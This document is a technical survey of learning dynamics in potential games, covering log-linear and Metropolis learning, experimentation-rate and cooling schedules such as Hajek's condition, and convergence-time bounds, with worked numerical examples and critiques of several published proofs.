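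The other early bounds, which Maddux and colleagues summarize briefly, cover narrower classes of games. Asadpour and Saberi (2009) studied routing games in which the cost of a road is a polynomial in its traffic. Their convergence time is exponential in 1/ε and in the degree of the polynomial. Maddux and colleagues report that it grows polynomially with the number of players in their text, but exponentially in their table. Montanari and Saberi (2008, 2010) studied players linked by a graph, and their worst-case time is exponential in both the number of players and 1/ε. Borowski and Marden later extended Shah and Shin's result to games with several groups of interchangeable players.

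In papers from 2010 to 2012, Auletta and co-authors instead studied the mixing time, the number of rounds until the distribution of play is within a chosen distance of the stationary distribution, whatever the starting profile. They also studied how play behaves before that point, under the name metastability. A pair at (B, B) with β = 20 is metastable because it appears settled for hundreds of thousands of rounds and then leaves.

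Mixing can take much longer than reaching a good outcome. If (A, A) and (B, B) both had a payoff of 1, a pair that started at (B, B) would already be at an efficient equilibrium. But the stationary distribution gives the two equilibria equal weight, and at β = 10 the distribution of the pair's play would take about 15,000 rounds to come within 1/4 of it in total variation distance. The bound by Maddux and colleagues rests on the mixing time, so it includes these rounds even when they don't improve anyone's payoff.

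### Comparing only two actions

In binary log-linear learning, a revising player needs to know only two payoffs, because it draws one trial action at random and uses the log-linear formula to choose between that action and its current one. If the player can draw from its whole action set, the stationary distribution is the same as under the full rule, which compares all actions. Maddux and colleagues prove a time bound for the binary rule that is only eight times their bound for the full rule. They ask whether knowing two payoffs per revision is really almost as good as knowing all of them, or whether their bound for the full rule is loose.

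The binary rule was designed for players that cannot reach every action from their current one, such as a robot that can only move to a neighbouring cell. For these players, applying the log-linear formula to only the reachable actions can select the wrong profile. Suppose two players always receive the same payoff. The row player chooses U or D, and the column player is a robot in a corridor with cells L, M and R. The payoff is 1 at (D, L), 0.8 at (U, R), 0 at (U, L) and (U, M), and −1 at the other two profiles.

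To get from (U, R) to (D, L), the robot has to walk from R to L while the row player stays at U. Its step to M lowers its payoff by 0.8. From M it can reach all three cells, and the resistance of its step to L is the payoff gap between L and the best of them, R, which is another 0.8. The total resistance is 1.6, compared with 1 for leaving (D, L), so only the worse profile, (U, R), is stochastically stable. Under the binary rule, the robot at M compares L only with M. Both give it a payoff of 0, so this step has no resistance. The total falls to 0.8, and (D, L) is stochastically stable.

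Hasanbeig and Pavel (2018), in *From Game-theoretic Multi-agent Log-Linear Learning to Reinforcement Learning*, state the two conditions for Marden and Shamma's general theorem. Each player must be able to get from any action to any other through a sequence of allowed moves, and must be able to reverse every move. The stochastically stable profiles are then exactly the potential maximizers. Hasanbeig and Pavel also let several players revise in the same round and argue that this speeds up learning. However, if a mismatched pair in the A/B game revises together at a high β, the two players will usually just swap actions and remain mismatched.

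Metropolis learning also compares the current action with one action drawn at random, but it always accepts an improvement. In the A/B game at β = 10, Metropolis learning and the binary rule both take about 1,620 rounds to get from (B, B) to (A, A). This is twice as long as log-linear learning takes, because with two actions, half of the random draws return the current action and leave the player no chance to switch in that round.

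With more actions, Metropolis learning can be faster than log-linear learning. Suppose a player has slipped from an action worth 0.9 to one worth 0.2 and considers a third, worth 0.3. Under log-linear learning, resistance is the loss relative to the best reply, so the third action has a resistance of 0.6. Under Metropolis learning, it is the loss relative to the current action, so the move is an improvement and has no resistance. Jaleel and Shamma generalize this comparison by dividing the profiles into sets called cycles, which play usually explores completely before leaving. The time to leave a cycle is of order exp(βH), where H is its exit height. If a set is a cycle under both rules, its exit height is never larger under Metropolis learning. This speeds up escapes from poor equilibria, but it can also make play less steady at good ones.

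Jaleel and Shamma prove, however, that log-linear learning reaches an equilibrium sooner than Metropolis learning at low temperatures if every player has enough actions. Metropolis learning allows shorter paths, since any better reply will do, but it has to wait for the random draw to produce one. With n players and unique best replies, roughly n^(q−1) actions per player are enough, where q is the largest ratio, over all starting profiles, of the longest best-reply path to the shortest better-reply path. For 15 players and q = 2, that is 15 actions.

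They also simulated 15 sensors scattered over a square grid. Each sensor could be on or off, and its payoff was the number of grid points that it alone covered, minus a running cost. In 20 short runs at a low temperature, log-linear learning took 43 rounds on average to reach an equilibrium and Metropolis learning took 64. The average total payoffs at these equilibria were almost equal, at 229.6 and 230.1. Log-linear learning reached the best possible payoff, 247, once and Metropolis learning reached it three times, which is too few cases to show that either rule reaches it more often.

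Longer runs at three temperatures again showed the trade-off between accuracy and speed. At τ = 0.001, neither log-linear learning nor Metropolis learning found the best configuration in a million rounds. At τ = 0.004, both did, and Metropolis learning was much faster. At τ = 0.0096, both found it quickly, but Metropolis learning repeatedly left it for long periods, while log-linear learning returned almost immediately when it left.

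The theory does not explain these last differences. If a player has only two actions, the best reply is either the current action or the alternative, so both rules assign the same resistance to every switch. Log-linear learning is then more likely to switch, but by at most a factor of two. Much of the difference in the long runs may therefore be due to chance. The result on exit heights does not depend on the simulation, but the heights can differ between the two rules only if some player has more than two actions.

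### Adding a separate experimentation rate

Some versions of log-linear learning have both a temperature and an experimentation rate. Maddux and colleagues analyse one in which the revising player chooses uniformly at random with probability ξ and otherwise follows the log-linear formula. The random choice ignores payoffs, so even a small ξ can stop the algorithm from selecting the better equilibrium.

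In the A/B game with β = 10, under the log-linear formula alone, a player leaves B with probability 0.0025 and A with probability 0.00005. With ξ = 0.01, random choice adds about 0.005 to each, raising them to 0.0074 and 0.0050. This cuts the long-run share of (A, A) from 0.98 to 0.59 and the average wait from (B, B) to (A, A) from 810 rounds to 270. To keep (A, A) as the only stochastically stable profile, ξ has to vanish faster than exp(−0.6β), the rate at which log-linear mistakes at (B, B) vanish. For general games, the guarantee by Maddux and colleagues contains an error term proportional to ξ that grows exponentially with the number of players, so it is useful only if ξ is exponentially small.

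A payoff-based version needs an experimentation rate for another reason, since its players can learn an action's payoff only by trying it. Marden and Shamma include such a version among their extensions of log-linear learning. All players can act in every round, and each follows two steps.

1. A player that did not experiment in the previous round repeats its action with probability 1 − ε. With probability ε it tries one of its other actions at random.
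2. In the round after an experiment, the player compares the payoff from the experiment with its payoff in the round before. It chooses between the two actions with the log-linear formula, using these two payoffs.

Here ε is an experimentation rate again. If experiments never overlapped, this would be binary log-linear learning slowed down by a factor of about 1/ε. When they overlap, a player can compare the payoff from its experiment with a payoff that another player's experiment has lowered. Suppose the pair is at (A, A) and the first player tries B, so both receive 0. In the next round the first player returns to A, but the second player tries B, and both receive 0 again. The second player sees no difference between this 0 and the previous one, so it keeps B half the time, and the pair then leaves (A, A) without either player knowingly accepting a loss.

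This sequence takes two experiments, so its probability is of order ε² at any temperature, and it can move play away from (B, B) just as easily. An ordinary departure from (B, B) takes one experiment and one log-linear mistake, so its probability is of order ε × exp(−0.6β). The temperature can favour (A, A) decisively only if ordinary departures from (B, B) are much more common than two-experiment ones, which requires ε to be much smaller than exp(−0.6β).

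The designer can ensure this by setting ε = exp(−mβ) with a large enough constant m. In the A/B game, m must exceed 0.6, and in other games the threshold depends on the payoff differences. With a smaller m, both equilibria are stochastically stable. If ε stays fixed at a small value while the temperature goes to zero, the pair spends about three quarters of its time at (A, A) and one quarter at (B, B). Further cooling does not help.

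Following the condition is expensive. For β = 10, approximate values are as follows.

| Rule | Long-run share at (A, A) | Average rounds from (B, B) to (A, A) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-linear learning | 0.98 | 810 |
| Payoff-based, ε = 0.01 | 0.75 | 6,000 |
| Payoff-based, ε = 0.0009 (m = 0.7) | 0.88 | 290,000 |
| Payoff-based, ε = 0.000045 (m = 1) | 0.97 | 8.7 million |

The wait grows roughly as exp((m + 0.6)β), a much larger exponent than if players had the missing information. At a moderate β, a designer may prefer an ε that breaks the condition and accept a lower share of good play.

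Lost messages can cause the same kind of failure even if nobody experiments on purpose. *Binary Log-Linear Learning with Stochastic Communication Links* (Muralidharan, Yan and Mostofi, 2014) studies players that guess their payoffs when a message from another player does not arrive. In its two-player example, the potential is 4 at the best profile and 3 at a lesser equilibrium, and the guesses favour the actions of the lesser one. A lost message can then pull a player away from the best profile but not from the lesser equilibrium. To leave the lesser equilibrium, a player must accept a loss of 1, which has a probability of order exp(−1/τ).

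If messages fail with a probability close to exp(−m/τ), the best profile is stochastically stable only when m is greater than 1. The paper's general condition is stricter and would require m ≥ 3 here. Engineers usually cannot make a radio link more reliable to match a lower temperature. With a fixed loss rate of 4 percent, m falls below 1 once τ is below about 0.31, and lowering τ further then moves the players towards the lesser equilibrium. Akyol and Vasconcelos found that link errors only rescale β, but their players respond to payoffs averaged over the errors, whereas the players here act on a wrong guess each time a message is lost.

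## Lowering the experimentation rate over time in better-reply learning

With a fixed experimentation rate, players continue to lose payoff by experimenting after they have found the best outcome. Lowering the rate over time reduces this loss, but if the rate falls too fast, players may stop experimenting before they find the best outcome.

### When safe experimentation finds the optimum

Marden and colleagues give two conditions under which safe experimentation works with a rate ε_t that changes from round to round. Let q_t = ε_t^n/(|A₁| × … × |Aₙ|), the bound from the fixed-rate proof on the chance that all n players hit a given optimal profile in round t. The rate ε_t must go to zero as t grows, and so must the product

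(1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − q_t).

The chance that the players have missed the profile in every round so far is at most this product. If the product goes to zero, the players find an optimum with probability one. The rest of the proof is the same as for a fixed rate, except that the bound (1 − ε_t)^n on the probability of optimal play afterwards now goes to one.

Since 1 − x ≤ exp(−x), the product is at most exp(−(q₁ + … + q_t)), which goes to zero if the q_t have an infinite sum. If the sum is finite, the product levels off above zero. The numbers of actions contribute only a constant factor to q_t, so the product goes to zero exactly when the powers ε_t^n have an infinite sum.

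Marden and colleagues suggest ε_t = t^(−1/n). Then ε_t^n = 1/t, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, though it grows slowly and reaches only about 14 after a million rounds. If ε_t falls as any faster power of t, the sum of ε_t^n is finite. In the A/B game, a pair at (B, B) with ε_t = 1/t moves to (A, A) in round t with probability 1/(4t²), and the chance that it never moves is 2/π, or about 64 percent. With ε_t = t^(−1/2), the probability in round t is 1/(4t), and the pair is certain to move eventually.

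The sum condition is sufficient for every identical-interest game, but a weaker condition is enough for some. If each player can find its correct action alone, the rates ε_t only need to have an infinite sum, so even ε_t = 1/t works.

Under these conditions, every player keeps drawing random actions forever, at ever longer intervals, because ε_t is at least as large as ε_t^n and so also has an infinite sum. Five players with ε_t = t^(−1/5) each make about 12,500 random draws in the first 100,000 rounds. The baselines eventually stop changing, but actual play converges only in probability, meaning that the chance that the players are away from the optimum in round t goes to zero.

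### The price of a slow decline

The exponent 1/n makes the rate fall very slowly when there are many players. The table gives the rounds in which the rate reaches 0.1 and 0.01. It also covers the rate t^(−1/(2n)), which two of the algorithms below use when players can switch freely between their actions.

| Players | t^(−1/n) reaches 0.1 | t^(−1/n) reaches 0.01 | t^(−1/(2n)) reaches 0.1 | t^(−1/(2n)) reaches 0.01 |
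|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10⁴ | 10⁴ | 10⁸ |
| 5 | 10⁵ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ | 10²⁰ | 10⁴⁰ |

At one round per second, five players using t^(−1/5) get down to 0.1 after 28 hours and to 0.01 after 317 years.

Finding the optimum can take longer still. In the A/B game with ε_t = t^(−1/2), the chance that a pair is still stuck at (B, B) after t rounds is about 0.82 × t^(−1/4), which is 8 percent after 10,000 rounds and 0.8 percent after 100 million. The pair is certain to leave eventually, but its average wait is infinite because this chance falls so slowly. The decreasing schedule gives a higher probability of (A, A) than a fixed rate of 0.1 only after about 7,700 rounds. By round one million, the probability is 97 percent with the decreasing schedule and 90 percent with the fixed rate.

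Larger groups fare much worse. In the earlier game, five players with three actions each can improve on the second action only by all trying the first at once. If they experiment at rate t^(−1/5), their chance of a successful joint trial in round t is 1/(243t), and the probability that they are still stuck after 10 billion rounds is 0.91. At a fixed rate of 0.1, they would wait 24 million rounds on average.

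Most of this delay comes from the constant in front of the schedule, which the two conditions do not restrict. If the players use 3t^(−1/5) instead, capped at 1, the chance of a joint trial becomes 1/t once the cap no longer binds, and the probability of remaining stuck after 100,000 rounds is below one in a thousand. But the experimentation rate is still 0.3 at that point, and it takes 24 million rounds to fall to 0.1.

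In some settings, the exponent does not have to depend on the number of players. For symmetric congestion games, *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (2026) proves convergence with exploration that falls as t^(−1/3) for any number of players. The players follow a different kind of rule, in which they gradually adjust the probabilities of their actions.

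### A rule that remembers two rounds

Safe experimentation requires players to have identical payoffs. *Distributed Coverage Games for Mobile Visual Sensor Networks* (Zhu and Martinez, 2010) extends decreasing rates to a game in which players' payoffs differ. Each player is a mobile camera on a grid that chooses a square and a camera setting. Every point on the grid has a value, which a camera learns only by observing the point. Cameras that observe the same point share its value equally. Processing also lowers a camera's payoff, and does so by more when the camera watches a larger area. This is a potential game, but each camera can move only to a neighbouring square in each round.

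One reason for lowering the experimentation rate over time was that, under the fixed-rate rules of Marden and colleagues, it is hard to work out how small the rate ε must be to achieve a given probability of equilibrium play. In Zhu and Martinez's synchronous algorithm, every camera acts in each round, and the algorithm does not store a baseline.

1. It compares its payoffs in the last two rounds and selects the action that earned more, or the latest one if they are equal.
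2. With probability 1 − ε(t), it plays that action.
3. With probability ε(t), it plays a different action, drawn uniformly from those it can reach.

The schedule for N cameras is

ε(t) = t^(−1/(N(D+1))),

where D is the largest number of moves a camera may need to get from one square to another. The proof considers blocks of D + 1 rounds, which are long enough for every camera to reach any square and for the two-round memory to fill up. If all N cameras have to experiment in each of these rounds, the probability is of order ε(t)^(N(D+1)), which is 1/t under this schedule. As in safe experimentation, the sum is just infinite.

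Zhu and Martinez prove that play converges in probability to the set of constrained Nash equilibria, where no camera can gain from a single allowed move. A camera at such an equilibrium might still do better on a distant square if every square on the way is worse.

The algorithm also does not select the best equilibrium. In the A/B game, where D = 1 and the schedule is t^(−1/4), two experiments are enough to leave either equilibrium. Suppose the pair is at (A, A) and one player tries B, so both receive 0. If either player experiments in the next round, both receive 0 again, and the tie makes them keep their latest, mismatched actions. The pair can leave (B, B) in the same way or by trying A together. Counting these routes shows that the probability of (A, A) converges to 0.6 and that of (B, B) to 0.4, and a slower schedule would not change these limits.

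### Maximising the total payoff

The second algorithm by Zhu and Martinez is asynchronous and aims at a global optimum, which they define as a profile with the highest sum of payoffs. This can differ from the profile with the highest potential. Suppose two cameras can each observe one of two points, worth 1 and 0.4, at no cost. If both observe the first point, each receives 0.5, for a total of 1. If they split up, the total is 1.4, but this is not an equilibrium because the camera with 0.4 would gain by joining the other. The potential is 1.5 when they share the first point and 1.4 when they split up, so the equilibrium that maximises the potential has a lower total payoff than the global optimum.

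In each round, one randomly chosen camera acts. With probability ε(t)^m, it tries a new action. Otherwise it chooses between its current action and its previous one with a log-linear formula in which the odds depend on ρ, an estimate of how much the total payoff differs between the two. If the current action is better by ρ, the odds of returning to the previous one are ε(t)^ρ to 1. The schedule is

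ε(t) = t^(−1/((D+1)(K+1)m*)).

Here m* is the largest possible difference ρ or 1/2, whichever is larger. Each camera sets its own m above 2m* and no higher than Km*, for some constant K, so experiments are rarer than any accepted loss. To estimate ρ, a camera must know how many others observe each point, so it has to communicate with its neighbours. The rule therefore uses more information than a payoff-based rule.

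The stated theorem is that the algorithm converges in probability to the global optima, and the journal version, *Distributed Coverage Games for Energy-Aware Mobile Sensor Networks* (Zhu and Martínez, 2013), makes the same claim. But the formula for ρ in the 2010 version contains an error. A camera that starts to observe a point should subtract the value it takes from others already there. The formula makes this deduction even if no other camera observes the point. In that case the deduction cancels the camera's whole gain from sensing and leaves only the difference in processing costs. In the two-point example, the formula gives a ρ of 0, although the true difference is 0.4. An implementation should make the deduction only for points that other cameras observe.

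The exponent also has a problem. It does not contain N, which would be a great advantage over the synchronous schedule, but the proof again uses blocks of D + 1 rounds. Only one camera moves per round, so ten cameras cannot all change position in a block of two rounds. The schedule may still work, but this proof does not show that it does.

### Accepting worse actions on purpose

The synchronous rule selects the potential maximiser if a player can keep a worse action with a probability that depends on the loss. Goto, Hatanaka and Fujita (2011) make this small change in *Payoff-based Inhomogeneous Partially Irrational Play for Potential Game Theoretic Cooperative Control* and call the algorithm PIPIP. Each player remembers its last two actions and payoffs, and its next action depends on how the payoff changed.

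1. If the latest payoff is at least as high as the one before, the player repeats its latest action with probability 1 − ε(t). With probability ε(t) it tries another action within reach.
2. If the payoff fell by Δ, the player tries an action other than its last two with probability ε(t). Otherwise it keeps the latest action with probability κ × ε(t)^Δ and goes back to the earlier one with the remaining probability.

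With n players, the schedule is again

ε(t) = t^(−1/(n(D+1))),

where D is now the largest number of moves any player may need between two of its actions. At κ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, a player that does not experiment accepts a loss of 0.3 about 25 percent of the time and a loss of 0.5 about 16 percent. At ε = 0.01 these figures are about 13 and 5 percent, so large losses become unacceptable faster than small ones.

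The theorem covers potential games in which players can reverse every move and get from any action to any other. Each player must always have at least three actions within reach, including the current one. A player who moves alone must change its payoff by less than 1, which the designer can ensure by rescaling payoffs. The constant κ must be greater than 1/(C − 1) and at most 1/2, where C is the largest number of actions within reach of any player. No such κ exists when C = 3, so at least one player needs at least four actions within reach. Under these conditions, the probability that the players are at a potential maximiser goes to one.

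Resistances explain why accepting losses helps. Under the synchronous rule of Zhu and Martinez, a player who experiments alone at an equilibrium and loses payoff goes back in the next round. Leaving therefore takes at least two experiments, regardless of how good the equilibrium is or how large the loss would be. Under PIPIP, a player can move alone. The experiment has resistance 1, and accepting a payoff loss of Δ adds Δ, so a move that lowers the payoff by Δ has total resistance 1 + Δ, and a move that doesn't lower it has resistance 1.

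A path of such moves from one profile to another needs the same number of experiments as its reverse. Every loss in one direction is a gain in the other, and in a potential game each gain or loss equals the change in potential. So the path's total resistance minus that of its reverse equals the potential at the start minus the potential at the end. A path from a potential maximiser to a profile with lower potential therefore always has a higher resistance than its reverse. Goto and colleagues use resistance trees to show that only the maximisers are stochastically stable.

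The limit on payoff changes keeps 1 + Δ below 2, the resistance of a route in which two experiments move play without anyone accepting a loss, as in the A/B game. That resistance does not depend on the potential, so if this route were the easier way out of every equilibrium, the potential would no longer determine the outcome.

For example, halving the payoffs in the A/B game with the useless actions C and D added makes (A, A) pay 0.5 and (B, B) pay 0.3. Leaving (A, A) then has resistance 1.5, and leaving (B, B) has resistance 1.3. The ratio of the long-run probability of (A, A) to that of (B, B) grows as ε^(−0.2), where 0.2 is the difference in potential. With two players and D = 1, the schedule is t^(−1/4), so (A, A) becomes ten times as likely as (B, B) only at about round 10²⁰. Shrinking the payoffs less would increase the difference in potential, but it would also bring the resistance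 of leaving (A, A) closer to 2.

### How fast the probabilities converge

The theorems so far do not establish how long convergence takes. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *On convergence rates of game theoretic reinforcement learning algorithms*, try to bound the time for a simpler version of the synchronous rule. Player i draws random actions in rounds 0 and 1. After that, it plays the better of its last two actions with probability 1 − ε_i(t) and draws from its whole action set with probability ε_i(t). If the last two actions are equally good, the more recent one counts as the better.

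Players may have different experimentation rates, but each rate must go to zero, and the product of the N players' rates must have an infinite sum over time, as in safe experimentation. Hu and colleagues state that play then converges to the stochastically stable states, which are pure Nash equilibria if the game is weakly acyclic under the best-reply definition. They call this convergence with probability one, but the theorem states convergence in probability.

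The error D(t) is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of all states in round t and their limits, so it lies between 0 and 2. Let ε_max(t) be the highest rate of any player in round t. For every sufficiently late round t* before t, the bound is

D(t) ≤ C × [ε_max(t*) + ε_max(t) + 2 exp(−S)],

where S is the sum, from round t* to round t − 1, of the product of all the terms ε_i(τ)|Aᵢ|. The two rates measure how far the stationary distributions at t* and t are from the limit. The exponential measures how much the players' situation in round t* still matters in round t. If the players also deviate from their schedules by amounts that shrink fast enough, the bound contains a further term for these deviations.

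Hu and colleagues consider the power schedules ε_i(t) = t^(−p/N)/|Aᵢ| with p between 0 and 1. A larger p makes the experimentation rate fall faster but makes the players forget their early play more slowly. Even at p = 1, the exponential term shrinks as 1/t for a fixed t*, which is no slower than the experimentation rate, t^(−1/N). The experimentation rate therefore limits the speed of convergence, and since it falls fastest at p = 1, they conclude that t^(−1/N) is the best power schedule.

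With this schedule, reducing the error to δ takes on the order of 1/δ^(N+1) rounds. The rate in round t* must be of order δ, so t* must be of order 1/δ^N. The exponential is then proportional to t*/t, so t must be larger than t* by another factor of 1/δ. With five players, halving the error takes 64 times as many rounds.

The argument for p = 1 is incomplete because it compares only the terms that depend on t and holds t* fixed. The bound also contains the rate at t*, so t* has to grow with t. Setting t* = t/2 gives an error of order t^(−p/N) for any p below 1, while the best choice of t* at p = 1 gives t^(−1/(N+1)). For five players, these orders are t^(−0.18) at p = 0.9 and about t^(−0.167) at p = 1. By this bound, an experimentation rate that falls slightly more slowly than t^(−1/N) eventually does better.

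The bound fails in a simple case. Suppose a single player has two actions and starts with the worse one. The recommended rate is 1/(2t), and half of all random draws return the current action, so the player tries the better action in round t with probability 1/(4t). The chance that the player is still using the worse action falls only as t^(−1/4), whereas the bound would allow at most t^(−1/2). Reducing this chance to δ therefore takes about 1/δ⁴ rounds rather than 1/δ². The proof assumes that the process can jump between any two states in one round, but a state contains the last two profiles, so one round cannot change it completely. The slower schedule of Zhu and Martinez avoids this problem because their proof uses blocks of rounds. The constant in front of the schedule matters here, as it does in safe experimentation. With a rate of 2/t from the second round on, the chance of still using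 the worse action would fall as 1/t.

The constant C is also enormous. By Hu and colleagues' formula, C is about 5 × 10³⁰ for the A/B game with equal rates, and the guaranteed time to reach an error of 0.1 is about 10⁹⁷ rounds. They acknowledge that the bound may be conservative, especially with many players and action profiles.

Unequal experimentation rates make C even larger, so Hu and colleagues infer that unequal rates could slow learning. In the A/B game, if one player experiments half as often as the other, the formula multiplies C by about four billion. The actual effect is much milder, because the chance that both players try A in the same round is proportional to the product of their rates and so only halves.

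### Faster decay in practice

Goto and colleagues warn that their own schedule takes too long to reach a small rate when n(D + 1) is large. They tested it with four robots on a nine-by-six grid. Without obstacles, D is 8 and the schedule is t^(−1/36), which is still 0.83 after 700 rounds. It would take about 5 × 10²⁹ rounds to reach 0.15, the fixed rate they used for the robots. A schedule for 100 customers in Hu and colleagues' smart-grid simulation was also nearly constant, falling only from 0.1 to 0.093 over 2,000 rounds.

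For practical use, they advise lowering the rate faster by some heuristic or keeping it fixed at a small value. This gives only the weaker guarantee familiar from fixed rates, applied here to potential maximisers. The closer to one the designer wants the probability of potential maximisers to be, the smaller the final rate must be. The final rate must be positive, but how quickly the rate reaches it does not matter. A heuristic that lowers the rate to zero has no such guarantee and can leave the players stuck, as the schedule 1/t does in the A/B game.

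A positive floor can also give better results when the number of rounds is limited. Suppose a pair at (B, B) uses safe experimentation with ε_t = t^(−1/2) but never lets the rate fall below 0.05. The rate reaches this floor in round 400, and by round 10,000 the pair plays (A, A) with probability 0.95. Without the floor, the probability in round 10,000 is 0.91, and it catches up only after about 100,000 rounds.

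## Lowering the temperature over time in log-linear learning

Cooling starts players at a high temperature and then lowers it. The aim is to combine the short waits of a high temperature with the good long-run play of a low one. As with a decreasing experimentation rate, the players may stop moving too early.

The theory comes from simulated annealing, an optimization method that searches for the state with the lowest cost. Simulated annealing is the same as Metropolis learning with a falling temperature τ if the states are the action profiles, the cost is −Φ, and each move changes one player's action. A player's loss from changing actions equals the drop in Φ, so the players can carry out the search together even if none of them knows Φ.

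### Hajek's condition

The depth of a suboptimal profile measures how hard it is to leave for a better one. It is the smallest amount by which the potential must fall below its starting value along a path of single-player changes to a profile with a higher potential. The greatest such depth in the game is d*, which Robini and Reissman (2011) call the critical height. They measure the barrier to an optimal profile rather than to any better one, but the maximum is the same.

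Hajek (1988), in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*, found the exact condition for success. Suppose the temperature never rises and goes to zero. Then the probability that simulated annealing is at an optimum goes to one if and only if the sum

exp(−d*/τ₁) + exp(−d*/τ₂) + exp(−d*/τ₃) + …

is infinite.

*Probability and Algorithms* (1992) explains that an algorithm in a trap of depth d* makes an endless series of attempts to get out, each of which succeeds with probability of order exp(−d*/τ_t). By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, infinitely many attempts succeed if these probabilities have an infinite sum. If the sum is finite, only finitely many succeed, and possibly none.

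To find the fastest schedule that passes, try τ_t = c/ln t for some constant c. Then

exp(−d*/τ_t) = exp(−(d*/c) ln t) = t^(−d*/c).

The sum of these powers is infinite exactly when d*/c is at most 1, so c must be at least d*. Hajek's paper uses ln(1 + t), which avoids dividing by zero in round 1. Schedules that cool much faster, such as τ_t = 1/t or a one percent drop in temperature per round, make the sum finite for every positive d*, so they fail whenever the game has a trap.

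Hajek's condition has the same form as the condition for safe experimentation, but with a different exponent. Log-linear learning corresponds to an experimentation rate of ε = exp(−1/τ), so logarithmic cooling means ε_t = t^(−1/c), and Hajek's condition requires the sum of ε_t^d* to be infinite. The exponent d* is a potential difference, which can be much smaller than the exponent for safe experimentation, n, the number of players who might have to experiment at once.

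Hajek also proved that, for each trap of depth d, the probability of being at its bottom goes to zero if and only if the sum of ε_t^d over t is infinite. So even when the constant c is below d*, this probability goes to zero for traps of depth at most c, and the players can get stuck permanently only in deeper ones.

### Cooling the A/B game

In the A/B game, a pair leaving (B, B) has to pass through a mismatched profile, where the potential is 0, so the depth of (B, B) is 0.6. (B, B) is the only trap, because either player can improve on a mismatched profile by copying its partner, and therefore d* = 0.6.

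With c = 0.6, the inverse temperature in round t is β_t = (ln t)/0.6, so exp(0.6β_t) = t and a revising player at (B, B) picks A with probability 1/(1 + t). These probabilities sum to infinity, so the pair is certain to reach (A, A) eventually, even though about half of all departures from (B, B) lead straight back. The average wait, however, is infinite. If the pair is still at (B, B) in round 10, the chance that it has not reached (A, A) is about 10 percent by round 1,000 and 0.3 percent by round one million.

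With c = 0.3, the probability of leaving (B, B) in round t is 1/(1 + t²), and the sum of these probabilities over all rounds is finite. From round 10 onwards, the sum is about 0.105. About half of the departures succeed, so a pair still at (B, B) in round 10 has about a 5 percent chance of ever reaching (A, A).

The change between these two cases is gradual, as the same calculation shows for other constants.

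| c | Chance of leaving (B, B) in round t falls like | Chance of ever reaching (A, A) from (B, B) in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | t^(−2) | 5% |
| 0.4 | t^(−1.5) | 27% |
| 0.5 | t^(−1.2) | 79% |
| 0.6 | t^(−1) | 100% |

A player at (A, A) picks B with probability close to exp(−β_t) = t^(−1/c). If c is below 1, these probabilities have a finite sum, so the pair leaves (A, A) only finitely often. With c between 0.6 and 1, the pair therefore settles there permanently with probability one. If c is 1 or more, the pair keeps leaving (A, A) forever, at ever longer intervals, and play converges only in probability, which is all that Hajek's theorem guarantees.

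### More than two actions

Hajek's theorem is about simulated annealing, which, like Metropolis learning, measures a step's loss relative to the current action. Log-linear learning measures it relative to the best reply, so with three or more actions it can assign a step a higher resistance, and the depth has to be recalculated.

In one example game, two players each choose A, B or C and receive the same payoff, which is 1 at (A, A), 0.6 at (B, B), 0.5 at (C, C), 0.3 at (C, A) and (C, B), and 0 elsewhere. Under Metropolis learning, the easiest way out of (B, B) is through (C, B) and (C, A) to (A, A). The potential falls from 0.6 to 0.3 along this path, so the depth of (B, B) is 0.3.

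Under log-linear learning, the column player's best reply at (C, B) is C, with a payoff of 0.5. Moving to A, with a payoff of 0.3, now has a resistance of 0.2. Simply adding the resistances along the path gives 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, which suggests that c must be at least 0.5.

That overstates the problem, because the pair can also reach (C, A) through (C, C). At (C, B), the column player can easily move to its best reply, C. The pair then waits at (C, C), and its next departure is as likely to lead to (C, A) as back to (C, B). The extra resistance of 0.2 delays the pair at (C, C) but doesn't make the escape from (B, B) any rarer, so the true depth is still 0.3.

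The same detour works in every potential game in which a revising player can choose from its whole action set. The player can reach any inferior action through the best reply without the potential falling lower than it would on the direct step. So d* is the same for log-linear, binary log-linear and Metropolis learning, and all three need the same c, though they can differ in how long they take.

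If players can reach only some of their actions, the detour may not exist. In the earlier example of a robot in a corridor, log-linear learning over the reachable cells made the worse profile stochastically stable. Slow cooling wouldn't fix this, because the probability that the pair plays the worse profile would go to one. The designer has to use the binary rule instead.

### Tatarenko's convergence results

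Most early results on log-linear learning take time to infinity at a fixed β and only then let β go to infinity. Tatarenko (2014), in *Proving convergence of log-linear learning in potential games*, points out that this does not imply convergence in probability to the potential maximizers, and instead lets β and time go to infinity together. The paper gives conditions under which play does not converge, and shows how to design β and the payoff functions so that the distribution of play converges to one that gives positive probability only to potential maximizers.

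The condition depends only on the ratio of c to the depth, and the depth scales with the payoffs. Halving every payoff in the A/B game lowers the depth from 0.6 to 0.3, so c = 0.3 is then enough. An engineer who designs the payoffs can therefore satisfy the condition by scaling them down instead of raising c. Both changes have the same effect on every choice probability, so neither is faster.

A companion paper, *Log-linear learning* (Tatarenko, 2014), extends the result to games with continuous actions, such as choosing a transmission power or a position on a line. It gives a way to set β that guarantees convergence in probability to the set of potential maximizers in both discrete and continuous games.

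Convergence is weaker with continuous actions because a player never plays the best action exactly. If a player's payoff is −x², so that its best action is x = 0, log-linear choice gives roughly a normal distribution around 0 with variance τ/2. If a trap elsewhere in the game requires the schedule τ_t = 0.6/ln t, the standard deviation is 0.15 after a million rounds and still 0.10 after a trillion. Discrete actions don't have this problem, since the probability of an inferior action falls as a power of t.

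Tatarenko returned to the subject in a book chapter, *Logit Dynamics in Potential Games with Memoryless Players* (2017). Maddux and colleagues credit Tatarenko's 2017 work with an asymptotic convergence rate for a time-varying β. Such a rate describes only sufficiently late rounds, so a designer can't use it to work out how many rounds are enough. Maddux and colleagues fill this gap for a fixed β with their own bound.

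In the A/B game, if c is above 0.6, the pair eventually escapes from (B, B) fast enough for its distribution to stay close to the stationary distribution for the current β_t. The ratio of the probability of (B, B) to that of (A, A) is then about exp(−0.4β_t) = t^(−0.4/c), where 0.4 is the difference in potential. With c = 1, the probability of (A, A) is about 0.94 in round 1,000 and 0.996 in round one million. With c = 2, these probabilities are about 0.76 and 0.94.

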